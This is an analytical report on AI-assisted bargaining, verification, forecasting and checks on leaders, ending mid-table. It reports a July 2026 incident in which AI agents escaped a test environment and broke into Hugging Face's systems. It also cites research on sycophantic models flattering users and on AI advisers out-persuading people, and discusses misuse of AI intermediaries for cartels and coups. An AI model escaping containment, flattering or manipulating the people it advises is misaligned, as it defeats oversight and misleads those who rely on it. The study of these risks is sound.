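Better models should waste less value, but the 1983 theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite, mentioned in the previous section, still applies to them. It covers cases where a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them and neither can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. No procedure can then guarantee every worthwhile trade unless someone takes part unwillingly or money comes in from outside. The theorem assumes that each party acts in its own interest, so it also applies to a delegate that faithfully represents one.

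For example, a seller and a buyer might each value an object at anything from 0 to 1, independently and with all values equally likely. The buyer values it more half the time, and in those cases the average difference is 1/3. If all those trades took place, the expected gain would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Now a mediator asks both parties for their values, arranges a trade whenever the buyer's figure is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two figures. Suppose the buyer's true value is 0.6 and the seller is honest. If the buyer is honest too, its expected gain is 0.09. If the buyer claims 0.4, some trades are lost but the others are cheaper, and its expected gain rises to 0.12. The seller likewise has an incentive to overstate its value. In the standard solution, where each party reports the figure that is best for it given how the other reports, they trade only if the buyer's true value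 exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

A difference of size g between the two values occurs with density 1 − g, so the expected gain is now

∫ g(1 − g) dg, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

The expected gain from trade is about 0.141 out of an ideal 0.167, so about 16% of the possible gain is lost. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this case. About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

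If the mediator charged the buyer the seller's stated value and paid the seller the buyer's, neither could improve their own price by lying. But the mediator would have to cover the difference, which would average 1/6 per negotiation, an amount equal to the entire average gain from trade.

Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator, and hopes for designs in which this seldom helps them or is hard to do well. Supporters of such tools put some hope in repeated dealing, since nobody will believe a party known for pleading poverty. But a lie can damage a reputation only if it is discovered, and companies rarely publish what happened in their negotiations. The theorem also applies to a long series of deals if the series is treated as one larger bargain. The loss may shrink, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will disappear. Some deals may also not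 be repeated, since a treaty on AI development might be signed only once.

Negotiating over more issues at once may also help. If one government cares most about inspections and another about money, each can concede on the issue it cares less about. A mediator could also limit how often a party may claim to be in a weak position, which works best when there are many similar issues and the mediator has a good idea of how they usually turn out. The agents in *Mind or Message?* usually missed an issue on which both sides already agreed, so they were not yet able to make much use of a longer agenda.

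The third suggestion is that real people don't calculate their best lie. If the best lie depends on details that nobody can work out, honesty may serve them just as well. This is plausible for two people haggling over a sofa, but a powerful AI delegate might be able to work out when a lie would help, so the argument gets weaker as delegates improve.

The loss may be small in many markets, but calculations that allow each side only a few possible values could be misleading about disputes where a deal might be worth almost anything to either side.

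### How an inspector can change the answer

Verification can make a principal willing to sign an agreement that no negotiator could persuade it to sign. Suppose two companies are considering a pause in a dangerous kind of AI training, with these invented payoffs. If both pause, each gets 3. If both continue, each gets 1. If one pauses while the other secretly continues, the one that pauses gets 0 and the other gets 4.

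Without monitoring, each company does better to continue whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the other continues. A chief executive who refuses to sign is therefore judging correctly. Without monitoring, it would be foolish to trust even a fair pause negotiated by a brilliant delegate.

Suppose an auditor catches secret training with probability q, after which the other company resumes training and both get 1. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 from honoring the pause when q is greater than 1/3. An auditor that missed more than half of all cheating could therefore still make the pause worth signing. If the auditor also wrongly accuses an honest company one time in ten, and an accusation ends the pause, it has to catch more than 40% of cheating.

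Each chief executive now has a reason to expect the other to keep their word, though neither has become wiser or more generous. Forethought believes that many agreements, particularly between countries, are out of reach today because they are too hard to monitor. A confidential auditor could also help because a company might accept an inspector that can't pass its trade secrets to a rival.

Monitoring still can't make an agreement work if a principal doesn't want it. If a chief executive expects to win an open race and values it at 3.5, more than he values the pause, getting caught wouldn't punish him, because it would only start the race he prefers. He wouldn't sign even if the auditing were perfect. This situation calls for better judgment or a board that can overrule him. The experiments described above tested negotiators, not inspectors, so the case for AI monitoring rests mainly on reasoning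 of this kind.

### Cartels, threats and shared mistakes

The same numbers could apply to a cartel in which the two companies get 3 each by keeping prices high, and either can get 4 by secretly undercutting the other. An auditor that catches undercutting more than a third of the time would keep the cartel together at customers' expense. Forethought lists price-setting and crime rings among the possible abuses, and fears that AI companies could collude against the rest of society.

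The secrecy that makes AI intermediaries useful in arms control could also help people organize a coup. Someone planning a coup needs to know that enough others will join, but asking them is dangerous because any of them might inform the authorities. A confidential AI intermediary could tell ten officers that eight of them were willing without naming any of the eight.

Tools that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Suppose A can damage B by 0.3 while losing 0.05 itself. B can normally ignore the threat, because A would only lose by carrying it out. But if A can show that its delegate will carry out the threat automatically, B would rather concede anything up to 0.3. B's best defence is to bind its own delegate in advance never to give in, so that A has nothing to gain from threatening. The outcome then depends largely on who commits first.

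Commitments can even prevent an agreement that both sides would accept. In the previous section's example, A would accept any share of at least 0.5 and B would concede up to 0.7. If A locks its delegate into demanding 0.65 and B locks its own into conceding no more than 0.55, they fight, even though any share from 0.5 to 0.7 would be acceptable to both. Companies already have some reason to experiment with such instructions. In Liang and Xu's simulations, the patience written into the agents' instructions explained 90% of the variation in how the gains were divided, and that patience need not match what delay really costs the company.

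It would also be dangerous for most delegates and mediators to run on the same model. When Liang and Xu had models bargain against copies of themselves, buyers received on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A single dominant model would therefore tilt many deals in the same direction. It could also fail everywhere at once. If ten mediators each had an independent one-in-ten chance of mishandling a certain kind of conflict, the chance that all ten would mishandle it is one in ten billion. If all ten ran on one model, that chance could be as high as one in ten. Real models learn from similar data and are not fully independent, so the chance for ten different models lies somewhere between these figures.

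In response, Forethought favours "defense-favoured" designs, versions of these tools that do more to protect people than to help those who would harm them. It argues that without better coordination, competition will push AI developers to race, and that society will need these tools to organise against misuse of them. It also thinks that companies will build most of the tools anyway, and that early work could still influence which versions appear, how seriously their makers take the dangers, and how widely people can use them.

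Forethought sees little potential for misuse in some cases, such as open facilitation of group discussions. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for public deliberation, is an early example. Forethought is less sure about the other cases and would welcome more analysis of which designs are safe.

The claim that someone will build these tools anyway is most convincing for commercial negotiation. Companies will pay for them, so outside effort adds least there. Forethought expects the market to neglect confidential monitoring because it needs a large upfront investment and its benefits are spread widely. It also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses. Deliberate effort would therefore make the most difference for monitoring between rivals, but that is also where it is hardest to stop people from using the secrecy to hide a cartel or a coup.

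## Improving leaders' judgment with AI

A chief executive might refuse even a perfectly enforced pause in AI development because he expects to win an open race. He may be right, but if he is wrong, an AI adviser might give him a better forecast of how the race would end. That would rescue the negotiations only if someone asked the system a useful question, the answer was accurate, and the chief executive read it, believed it, and accepted terms he had previously refused.

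### What an AI adviser would do

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes several tools of this kind. Automated deep briefings would prepare the facts relevant to a decision, as an executive assistant might. Reflection scaffolding would coach people by asking questions that help them work through difficult situations and understand themselves better. Guardian angels would run in the background and warn people who are about to do something they might regret.

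Forethought adds tools for "strategic awareness", a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Ambient superforecasting would let anyone type in a question, as in a search engine, and get a probability as good as a superforecaster's. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days ahead. Scenario planning on tap would work out where different choices might lead, and automated OSINT (open-source intelligence) would analyse public information about the state of the world.

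Suppose a minister is about to reject a treaty that limits AI training. The briefing would set out the offer and what inspectors found under earlier treaties. The forecaster would estimate the probability that the rival doubles its computing power if she refuses. The scenario planner would describe the next two years with and without the treaty. The coach would ask which clause she objects to most, and the guardian angel might flag an angry reply before she sent it.

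Forethought calls these early sketches and expects the real products to look different, but something close to ambient superforecasting already exists. The forecasting platform Metaculus offers Autocast, which forecasts any question a user types in. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, the commentator Richard Hanania and a Metaculus manager asked it about a war between the United States and China, and about whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100, a forecast nobody can check in time for it to be useful.

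### How good the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems assign probabilities to future events. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, which offers little reason to reject equal accuracy but does not show that the two are equal.

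The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it warns that the statistical link between those predictions and the present weakens with time. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' services, took this objection further in *Not So Fast*, its reply of the same month. It said that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and seldom updated their predictions, although research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. Its claim that Metaculus's human experts had beaten AI in every quarterly contest "by a large margin" was less fair, because the margin had almost disappeared by then.

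Metaculus collects fresh human forecasts for each of these contests. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then combined the Pros' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is

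100 × ln(q/p),

where p is the probability the Pros gave to what actually happened and q is the probability the bots gave. A negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series so far. The third column below translates each score into a forecast, for an event that happened and to which the Pros had given 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent forecast | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
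|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% | No |

The remaining gap is too small to matter to a minister. The Pros still have some advantage as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, in the newsletter Telling the Future, compares such results to exhibition matches and warns against concluding that AI necessarily matches human forecasters. The warning carries some weight because its writer works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters.

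A more serious doubt is whether the AI systems do more than copy market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench shows every entrant the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) checked whether entrants improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none did reliably better once Dominus allowed for luck across so many comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. On the benchmark's index, where a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always answers 50% gets 50, copying the price would have scored 70.9, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system.

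The institute also ran its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. These models lack the tools of the best entrants, so the figure understates what AI can do. Nobody has published the same comparison for the leading systems. How well AI does without a price matters to a leader in a secret negotiation, because no market sets a price on what the other side would accept.

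The Financial Times found a similar dependence when it tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI only matched the market, and it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's dipped below 90%. One decision can't establish that people forecast better than the market, but it shows how an AI system can reproduce the market's uncertainty.

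### The question a negotiator needs answered

A leader deciding whether to refuse a deal wants to know what will happen if they do, which is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but reports that about a year earlier the institute found AI systems significantly worse on conditional ones. The experts consulted for the post thought the systems were improving but still behind superforecasters.

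Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a system correctly tells the minister that if the talks fail, there is a 40% chance of war. Talks often fail because relations are already bad, and bad relations also lead to war, so the 40% may reflect bad relations more than the effect of her refusal. She needs to know how much her refusal would change the chance of war if everything else stayed the same. An AI system could try to estimate this by making forecasts for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, but no study shows how well it works.

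The institute's researchers want to test causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused, which they cannot do with real events. They will still have to guess whether skill at the game carries over to diplomacy, but the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might be similar in both.

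A government deciding whether to agree to limits on AI development would also be consulting forecasters on one of their weakest subjects. Human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year. Some experts think the underestimates were one large error that affected many related questions. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before, works poorly for a fast-moving technology. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't fix this, because it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that progress would lead to.

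Someone also has to think of the right question to forecast. *Request for Proposals*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that many accurate forecasts give no guidance. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to do anything differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful. The funder, which has since decided to close its forecasting fund, wanted tools that split a vague question, such as what a treaty's overall effect would be, into smaller questions whose answers can be checked later.

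The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions that forecasters answer. It recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, build a forecasting programme around these officials and include the forecasts in the briefings they already receive. Busy officials are more likely to see a forecast there than on a separate website.

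### Who acts on forecasts

Preseen's co-founder says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts, because they move fast when they see money to be made. The British start-up Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for how its industry will be regulated, and has worked for the British government. The article does not report what either client did differently because of the forecasts. A fund that follows a bad forecast often learns of it from its losses within weeks, while a minister who changes course on a forecast may wait years to find out whether it was right and has to explain the change to colleagues in the meantime.

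According to its chief executive, the Forecasting Research Institute's work has informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies, which set out the safeguards a company needs as its models become more capable. The institute has also advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at American and British agencies. Most of the details are confidential, but the chief executive gives one public example. Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, which helped persuade the funder of the forecasting programme mentioned above to invite proposals for better benchmarks.

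Critics answer that these examples show influence at most. They ask for a case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision, and think funders have spent enough money that there should be several by now. One critic suspected that the companies would have written much the same scaling policies without forecasts. He also thought the advice might have done harm, since the superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 1%, which he considered absurdly low. The superforecasters' accuracy on elections doesn't settle whether that estimate is right.

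A researcher who works on a platform for social science forecasts is more sympathetic but knew of no randomised trial of the effect of forecasts on decisions, and was running one. The researcher expects most organisations interested in forecasting to do nothing substantial with it. Confidentiality explains some of the lack of public examples, because governments don't publicise that a forecast changed their negotiating position. It can't explain all of it, since many charities and agencies publish their reasons for other decisions. There is much less evidence that forecasts change what leaders do than that the forecasts are accurate.

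### Why a good record may not persuade

Whether a leader believes a forecast matters more than the last few points of its accuracy, as the earlier example of a disputed prize shows. A puts its chance of winning at 0.85 instead of 0.6, so it demands 0.75 of the prize when B will concede only 0.7. If an AI system tells A that the chance is 0.6, and A gives this forecast a weight w and its own opinion a weight 1 − w, A's estimate falls to 0.85 − 0.25w and its demand to 0.75 − 0.25w. A deal requires a demand of no more than 0.7, so w must be at least 0.2.

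A therefore has to give the forecast a weight of only one fifth, where a weight of one would be complete deference. If the forecast is ten points too high, at 0.6, the necessary weight rises to a third. But if A gives a perfect forecast a weight of only 0.1, it still demands 0.725 and the talks fail. In this example, a mediocre forecast that the leader takes seriously does more good than a perfect one that the leader mostly ignores.

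Coefficient Giving notes that a record of accuracy, the obvious way to earn that trust, often fails to convince decision-makers. They have some reason to be skeptical. Metaculus compared its two teams on 99 questions and still couldn't tell which was better. A leader will face only a handful of grave crises, and a system's success at predicting car deliveries is weak evidence of how well it will do in a crisis.

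An AI's explanation of its forecast can help leaders when its track record doesn't. If the system writes that country A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war against country B because B has moved two divisions to the border, A's generals can check whether B has moved them. If they know from a secret source that the divisions are under strength, they can adjust the forecast instead of ignoring it. With only the number, they could only decide how far to defer to it. Explanations can also reveal a forecast's weaknesses. A central banker who read that the AI had relied heavily on market trackers would know not to treat its forecast as a second opinion on the market.

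The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the number, though. A language model, like a person, can write a fluent justification after the fact. Coefficient Giving suggested testing for this by asking the model why it gave its answer, changing the factor it names, and seeing whether the answer changes. If A's system would still give 0.6 after the two divisions had withdrawn, its explanation didn't reflect how it reached that number. Few leaders will run such a test themselves, but their staff could.

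Trust in these tools also depends on politics. Forethought accepts that doubts about bias may hold some of them back, and it favours public tests that compare AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. A reader of its newsletter doubted that tests would be enough, because half the intended audience would see a perfectly fair model as left-wing and the other half as right-wing. The reader suggested a separate model whose training data is entirely public. Trust is harder still between rival governments, since neither is likely to accept a forecast from a system built by the other's companies.

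### Advisers that flatter and advisers that persuade

People may trust AI systems most when those systems agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Two experiments with 1,604 participants then tested the effects of such flattery. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. People who dealt with a flattering model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

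These were private people in private quarrels, and a head of government has staff who can object. But the result is close to what makes negotiations fail. Suppose A's leader starts with an estimate of 0.78, which is too high but still allows a deal, because he demands only 0.68. If a flattering adviser raises his estimate to 0.85, he demands 0.75 and the deal is lost. He would get no warning from the conversation, because he would think the adviser unusually perceptive.

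A company that sells AI advisers also has a reason to make them agreeable if flattery brings customers back. Intent alignment doesn't obviously solve this, because the system has to judge whether a leader wants the truth or to feel he was right, and he may want both. Some leaders would ask for an adviser that argues against them by default.

A system with the opposite skill, changing a leader's mind, brings a different danger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This should encourage anyone who hopes an AI adviser could talk a proud leader into a sensible compromise, because people gave money rather than only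 telling a researcher their views.

But the same system could also talk a leader out of a good agreement, and he might feel equally well informed afterwards. This gives great power over the talks to whoever controls the system, whether that is the leader's own security service or a foreign government that has tampered with it. The company that built it may also have a stake in the advice, especially if the leader is asking whether to limit AI development. Persuading a donor in one conversation is easier than persuading a cabinet over several months, so the experiment doesn't show that AI could capture a government. But it does give leaders a reason to be wary of AI advisers they find convincing, which makes the honest ones less useful too.

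The best protection is probably to use several AI advisers from different makers and to have officials check the claims that matter. If two systems disagree about whether B has moved its divisions, the minister at least knows which fact to check. This takes time, and it works less well if the makers trained their systems on similar data.

### When a better-informed leader still refuses

Better information can prevent a deal if only one side has it. Suppose A and B both put A's chance of winning at 0.6, and both would accept any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7. A's AI system then discovers a weakness in B's defences that raises the true chance to 0.85. With this better judgment, A demands at least 0.75, but B doesn't know about the weakness and still won't concede more than 0.7. If B knew, it would concede up to 0.95 and the two would settle, but A, like Japan in 1904, can't reveal what it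 knows without spoiling its own attack. Countries that buy better forecasters separately may therefore find it harder to agree, at least for a while. A forecaster that both sides used and trusted would not have this effect, but neither side would willingly share its secrets with it.

Good forecasts can also cause conflicts that ignorance would have prevented. In the earlier example of an income shared over ten years, A attacks because it knows that its strength is about to decline. If A hadn't foreseen the decline, it would have kept the peace. A forecast that a rival's AI systems will make the rival much stronger within two years might likewise push a government towards sabotage or war.

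Sometimes a leader's judgment is already right, and a wiser adviser would only agree. The chief executives who turned down a pause that nobody could monitor are an example.

Forecasts only partly affect refusals that rest on values. If A's leader refuses because any concession hurts, an adviser can keep repeating the correct odds without moving him. A coach of the kind Forethought describes might do more, by helping him notice that he minds the word "surrender" more than losing the land. But he might equally conclude that he cares about the land more than he had thought, and reject an offer he would once have taken.

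An adviser's hardest case is a leader who profits personally from the conflict, since he may already know the odds. An AI system that served him faithfully might even help him hide his motive behind a series of plausible demands.

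## Checks on leaders who gain from refusing a deal

A leader who keeps the gains of a conflict and passes its costs on to others will turn down terms that most of his citizens would accept, however good his forecasts are. An institutional check can make him bear some of the costs, for example by putting his office or his fortune at risk, or it can let someone else accept the deal without him.

### How much accountability a deal needs

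In the running example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1, and fighting would cost it 0.1, so the country gains from any share above 0.5. B will concede up to 0.7. Suppose A's leader feels only a fraction c of the cost of fighting and gains g for himself. He then demands at least

0.6 − 0.1c + g.

If he feels the whole cost, he will accept B's offer of 0.7 as long as his private gain is no more than 0.2. If he feels none of it, he will refuse once the gain exceeds 0.1. With a gain of 0.25, as in the earlier version of the example, he refuses either way, so making him share his country's losses isn't enough.

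The risk of losing office can close the gap. Suppose a leader's office is worth 0.5 to him, and refusing the deal raises his chance of losing it by r compared with signing. His demand then falls by 0.5r. A leader who feels the whole cost and gains 0.25 from refusing demands 0.75 − 0.5r, so he settles if refusing adds at least ten percentage points to his risk of losing office. A leader who feels none of the cost settles only if it adds at least thirty.

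But r can also be negative, if a leader's generals are more likely to overthrow him for compromising than for fighting. Accountability then makes him more stubborn. If signing carried a risk of overthrow ten percentage points higher than fighting did, the first leader's demand would rise from 0.75 to 0.80.

### Which leaders start conflicts

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared how often different kinds of government started military conflicts in the decades after the Second World War. She sorted autocracies by whether insiders could punish the leader and whether those insiders were mostly soldiers or civilians. Autocracies where powerful civilians could hold the leader to account were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas and regimes built around one man were more belligerent than the civilian autocracies.

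Even without elections, a few dozen party officials may be an effective check on a leader if they can remove the leader and are wary of war themselves. Their wariness matters because officers in a junta can also punish a leader, but Weeks argues that they are more inclined than civilians to believe that force will work.

In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans analysed more than 80 years of conflicts and studied Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918. They found that leaders who expected to leave office in the ordinary way, for example by losing an election, had little to gain from a conflict and much to lose. Leaders who feared a coup or a revolution had little to lose and might save themselves by fighting. So the threat of removal restrains a leader best when he expects to survive losing office, and guaranteeing leaders a safe retirement may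 do more for peace than threatening them with execution.

These comparisons don't show how much adding one check would change an existing government. Weeks argues that regimes built around one man also tend to bring more aggressive men to power, so part of the difference may come from who rules. A leader who plans a war may also first get rid of the people who could stop him. Both studies cover conflicts that leaders started, whether or not the other side had made a reasonable offer. Blattman's broader claim, that unchecked power makes every cause of war worse, fits their results but is harder to test.

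### Why a second signature can kill a deal

Suppose A's parliament gets a vote on any settlement. The leader still demands 0.75 because of his private gain, while parliament would accept 0.5. If both must approve, an offer has to meet the higher demand, so B's offer of 0.7 still fails. If parliament can accept an offer over the leader's objection, an offer only has to meet the lower demand, so 0.7 succeeds.

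Requiring both the leader and parliament to approve a deal can also do damage. If a different leader would settle for 0.5 but a nationalist majority in parliament demands 0.65, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.65–0.7. If the majority demands 0.75, no deal is possible, and the check has caused the conflict. Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the US Senate twice refused to approve it, and the United States never joined the League of Nations he had designed.

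A demanding parliament does have one advantage for A. If B knows that parliament will reject anything under 0.65, B has a reason to offer that much at once. But if B thinks the leader is bluffing about what his parliament will accept, the two sides may fight even though there were deals both would have accepted.

If a legislature or board can accept a deal without the leader's consent, B might bribe or frighten a majority into accepting 0.3, which is worse for A than fighting, and the leader could not stop it. The choice between giving a legislature or board this power and giving it the power to block deals therefore depends on whether its leader is more likely to refuse good terms or to accept bad ones. With a pause in AI training, the two powers partly coincide, because directors who can halt a training run can carry out the pause against their chief executive's wishes, though they still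 need a rival willing to do the same.

### Giving overseers a machine that reads everything

A parliament or board can't judge well whether to overrule a leader if it knows only what he tells it. Official secrecy often leaves it in that position. Citizens can request documents, but an uncooperative institution can evade the request, and public inquiries are slow and expensive. In Britain, faulty evidence from the Post Office's Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Forethought thinks better scrutiny could have prevented them, and proposes "structured transparency", in which AI systems examine an institution's internal records on behalf of an oversight body.

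In the simpler version, the overseer requests the records, an AI system compares them with the institution's public statements and normal procedures, and a person reviews the most serious discrepancies. In the more ambitious version, the institution continuously deposits its records in a secure environment where no human can see the whole collection, and the AI system reports suspicious findings as they arise without releasing the underlying files. The institution could reply to an accusation by supplying further evidence.

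Human review matters because wrongdoing is usually rare. Suppose an agency holds a million records, of which 100 show real misconduct. A system that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one innocent record in a thousand produces about 1,090 flags. The system is useful because an inspector can read 1,090 records but not a million. But publishing the flags without review would produce about eleven false accusations for each true one.

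Forethought considers decent reliability on the basic task possible with present systems, but a recent investigation gives some reason for caution. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Working out what many cooperating AI agents were trying to do is harder than checking a ministry's press releases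 against its accounts, but an overseer of an AI company would need to ask that kind of question.

The technology is even harder to build when the institution falsifies its records. Forethought suggests starting with old scandals, such as the collapse of Enron, whose internal emails are now public. Developers could check whether their system finds the misconduct that investigators found. They could also help an inspector general, who already has legal access to an agency's files, check whether the agency had good grounds for withholding documents from the public.

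The politically easiest step is to give better software to a body that already has the records. This may need no new law, and the institutions under scrutiny have little chance to object. Continuous access to records would probably require legislation, which those institutions may resist. A leader with a private reason to refuse a deal has the most to lose from that legislation. Forethought hopes that voluntary trials will build support for it, but the institutions that least need watching may be the most willing to volunteer.

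AI could also help people choose the rules that hold a leader accountable. Forethought calls tools for this "charter tech". They would forecast how a constitution, treaty or company charter will work in practice. To do this, they would model who holds power and what each person wants, then look for ways to abuse the rules. They would also suggest safer wording that keeps the drafters' intention.

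Suppose a company has five directors, one of whom is the chief executive, and its charter lets him fill vacancies until the next annual meeting. Any three directors can dismiss him. If two of the others resign, he can appoint two friends, and the three of them control the board. A tool that checks charters should flag this risk before anyone resigns. Open-source software projects often change their rules, so developers could test the tool by comparing its predictions with what happens in those projects.

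The obstacle is again partly political, because a chief executive who already benefits from the vacancy rule won't want to change it. A charter tool is therefore most useful while the founders are still drafting the charter and don't know who will gain. The tool could also show an ambitious director which loophole to exploit. Forethought proposes making such tools widely available so that other directors can find the loophole too.

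### Why a company's own board may not be enough

The head of an AI company can gain wealth and fame from winning a race to build more powerful systems, while an accident might mostly hurt people who have never dealt with the company. Ordinary corporate accountability does little about this, because the chief executive answers to shareholders, who may also profit from the race. Directors may pose the same problem as the officers in Weeks's juntas. They can dismiss a chief executive who races too recklessly, but they may share his belief that racing will pay.

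Courts could make the company pay for some of the harm it causes others. In an earlier example, a chief executive valued a pause at 3 and an open race at 3.5. Suppose the race also imposes an expected loss of 5 on everyone else. If the law made the company pay a share s of that loss, and the chief executive counted the company's payments in full, racing would be worth 3.5 − 5s to him. He would prefer the pause once s exceeded 0.1. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and courts can't collect damages after a disaster that kills everyone. For the worst dangers, someone therefore has to be able to inspect the company and stop it beforehand.

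### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with four layers.

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
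2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the findings and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. They promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees will "aim" to review compliance by the same date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not adopt a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. One company's auditor may therefore be much stricter than another's.

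No one can sue a signatory simply for breaking the accord, but it may still acquire some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A lawyer might argue that a developer without an external auditor had been careless because all its main competitors had promised to hire one. The signatories also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

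The board committee comes closest to having power over a chief executive, because directors can overrule or dismiss him. But being independent of him wouldn't make its members feel the losses of people outside the company, and the committee doesn't give those people the power to stop a training run.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, as part of a wider proposal on the pace of AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the arrangement on the grounds that some evidence about safety is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so evaluators examine it privately and publish their conclusions.

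The two companies then agreed to rather different terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe Anthropic's agreement with METR. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, give details of Apollo's terms.

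| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people, with company computers and office space | Six people, for four months |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
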